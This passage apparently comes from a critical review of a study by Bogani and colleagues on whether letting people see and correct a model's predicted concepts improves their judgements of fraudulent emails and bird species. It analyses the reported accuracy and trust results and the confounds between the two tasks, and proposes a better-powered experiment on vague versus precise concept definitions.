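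The concepts did help with the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts but couldn't correct them judged 68 per cent of these emails correctly, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the model's answer. The concepts may have given people a reason to doubt a wrong answer. But this result comes from at most six different emails, and there was no such benefit for birds. The averages for birds imply that when the model was wrong, people were right roughly 70 per cent of the time without support, 55 per cent with the answer alone, and 50 per cent with concepts they could see but not correct. The clearer concepts were therefore no better here at helping people catch the model's mistakes.

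### Who corrects concepts, and what they gain

About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds). The others mostly used the feature as intended. Across the whole group, people changed 22 per cent of the wrong email concepts and 9 per cent of the right ones. For birds, the figures were 33 and 5 per cent.

Corrections didn't help with emails, where people were right 82 per cent of the time after changing a concept and 83 per cent when they changed nothing. With birds, they were right 88 per cent of the time after a change and 79 per cent otherwise. Leaving out the people who never corrected anything raises the group's score on birds to 86 per cent. That is better than the 79 per cent for the model's answer alone, but the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

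Since people chose whether to make corrections, those who did may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that motivation can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out people who made no corrections had no comparable effect with emails. But their detailed results show that when these people were left out, the estimated odds of a right answer, compared with people who had no support, rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times as high with emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 times as high with birds. Motivation could therefore explain a good part of the gain.

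A better argument comes from comparing the pictures judged by people who made at least one correction. Their odds of being right were almost three times as high on pictures where they had corrected a concept, after adjusting for differences between people and between pictures. Some participants being keener overall can't explain this, but people may have corrected concepts on the pictures they happened to study more closely.

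The effects on trust were small. An eight-statement questionnaire found no overall difference between the groups. People who had corrected concepts agreed less that the system could do better than a human novice. On a scale from 1 to 7, their median was 3.5 compared with 4 for emails, and 4 compared with 5 for birds. Seeing the model's mistakes may have lowered their opinion of it, which isn't necessarily bad when the model is wrong one time in five. Compared with people who had no support, only those who could correct concepts were more confident in their own answers, and only with birds.

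### Why the two tasks do not isolate vagueness

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts should be as objective and easy to identify as possible. Their email concepts were indeed vaguer. When two of the researchers marked the concepts independently, they agreed on 90 per cent of the marks for birds and 74 per cent for emails. But the tasks differed in several other ways, any of which could explain why corrections helped only with birds:

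- **Familiarity.** Most people have seen fraudulent emails, but few can tell these sparrows apart. Participants gave the highest confidence rating to 25 per cent of their answers on emails and 12 per cent on birds, so they had less reason to consult the model about emails.
- **The link to the outcome.** When the outcome predictor received the datasets' own concept labels, it was right about 93 per cent of the test emails and all of the test birds. Correct concepts were therefore worth more with birds.
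- **The model's mistakes.** On a large set of test emails, the concept predictor found only 7 per cent of the requests to open an attachment and 24 per cent of the requests for a reply. The bird model made different mistakes, so people had different things to correct.
- **Who remained in the study.** The researchers excluded 38 per cent of the participants in the bird study, mostly for failing attention checks, but only 9 per cent in the email study.

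Both studies also gave people concept names and definitions that differed from those in the training data. The email model had learned "curiosity", but people saw "update notification". The bird model had learned "brown crown", which is a colour, but people saw "crested head", which the instructions defined as a tuft of feathers. Someone could therefore follow the definition on the screen correctly and still give the model the wrong value.

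The email task was also less realistic than it looks, because Bogani and colleagues removed the senders' addresses so that people couldn't rely on a clue the model didn't have. Real users would see the addresses and might gain less from the concepts.

### How to test vagueness itself

A direct test would keep the task the same and change only the definition. Suppose a bank shows two groups of people the same payments, with the same fraud predictions and the same boxes lit up for each payment. One group reads that "unusual amount" means out of character for the customer. The other reads that it means more than ten times the customer's median payment over the last 90 days. Any difference in their decisions then comes from the wording. Before the test, other people should mark which payments have an "unusual amount" under each definition, to check that they agree more often when using the precise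 one.

Deciding which boxes are wrong is hard because, under the vague definition, a box may have no right value for a borderline payment. The bank could plant mistakes on payments where almost everyone agrees under both definitions, but vagueness matters least there, so the test also needs borderline payments. For these, the researchers can ignore whether a correction was right and check only whether the person reached the right verdict on fraud.

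The researchers could randomly choose who must check the concepts before answering, to separate the effect of correcting from motivation. Other groups should see only the prediction, or boxes lit at random, as with the fraud analysts' fake explanations. The researchers should also report results separately for payments the model gets right and payments it gets wrong, since a definition that helps people follow good advice might also make them follow bad advice.

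Such a test needs more people than these studies had. Suppose each person judges ten payments and is right about 80 per cent of the time, and the precise definition adds four percentage points. Researchers would need about 157 people in each of the two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent level, whereas Bogani and colleagues had 85 to 95 per group. If the model is wrong about two of the ten payments, researchers with groups of 157 could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more on those two. If familiarity changes the definition's effect by four points, detecting that change would take four groups of about 314 people each.

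A bank is unlikely to have 300 fraud analysts to spare, but it could have each analyst judge hundreds of payments, half under each definition. However, an analyst who has read the precise definition, "ten times the median", may keep applying it after switching to the vague one. Giving everyone the vague definition first would avoid this, but the bank couldn't then separate the effect of the precise definition from the effect of practice. A bank with few analysts could instead give each analyst one definition throughout, and compare her decisions with those she made on similar payments before she saw any concepts.
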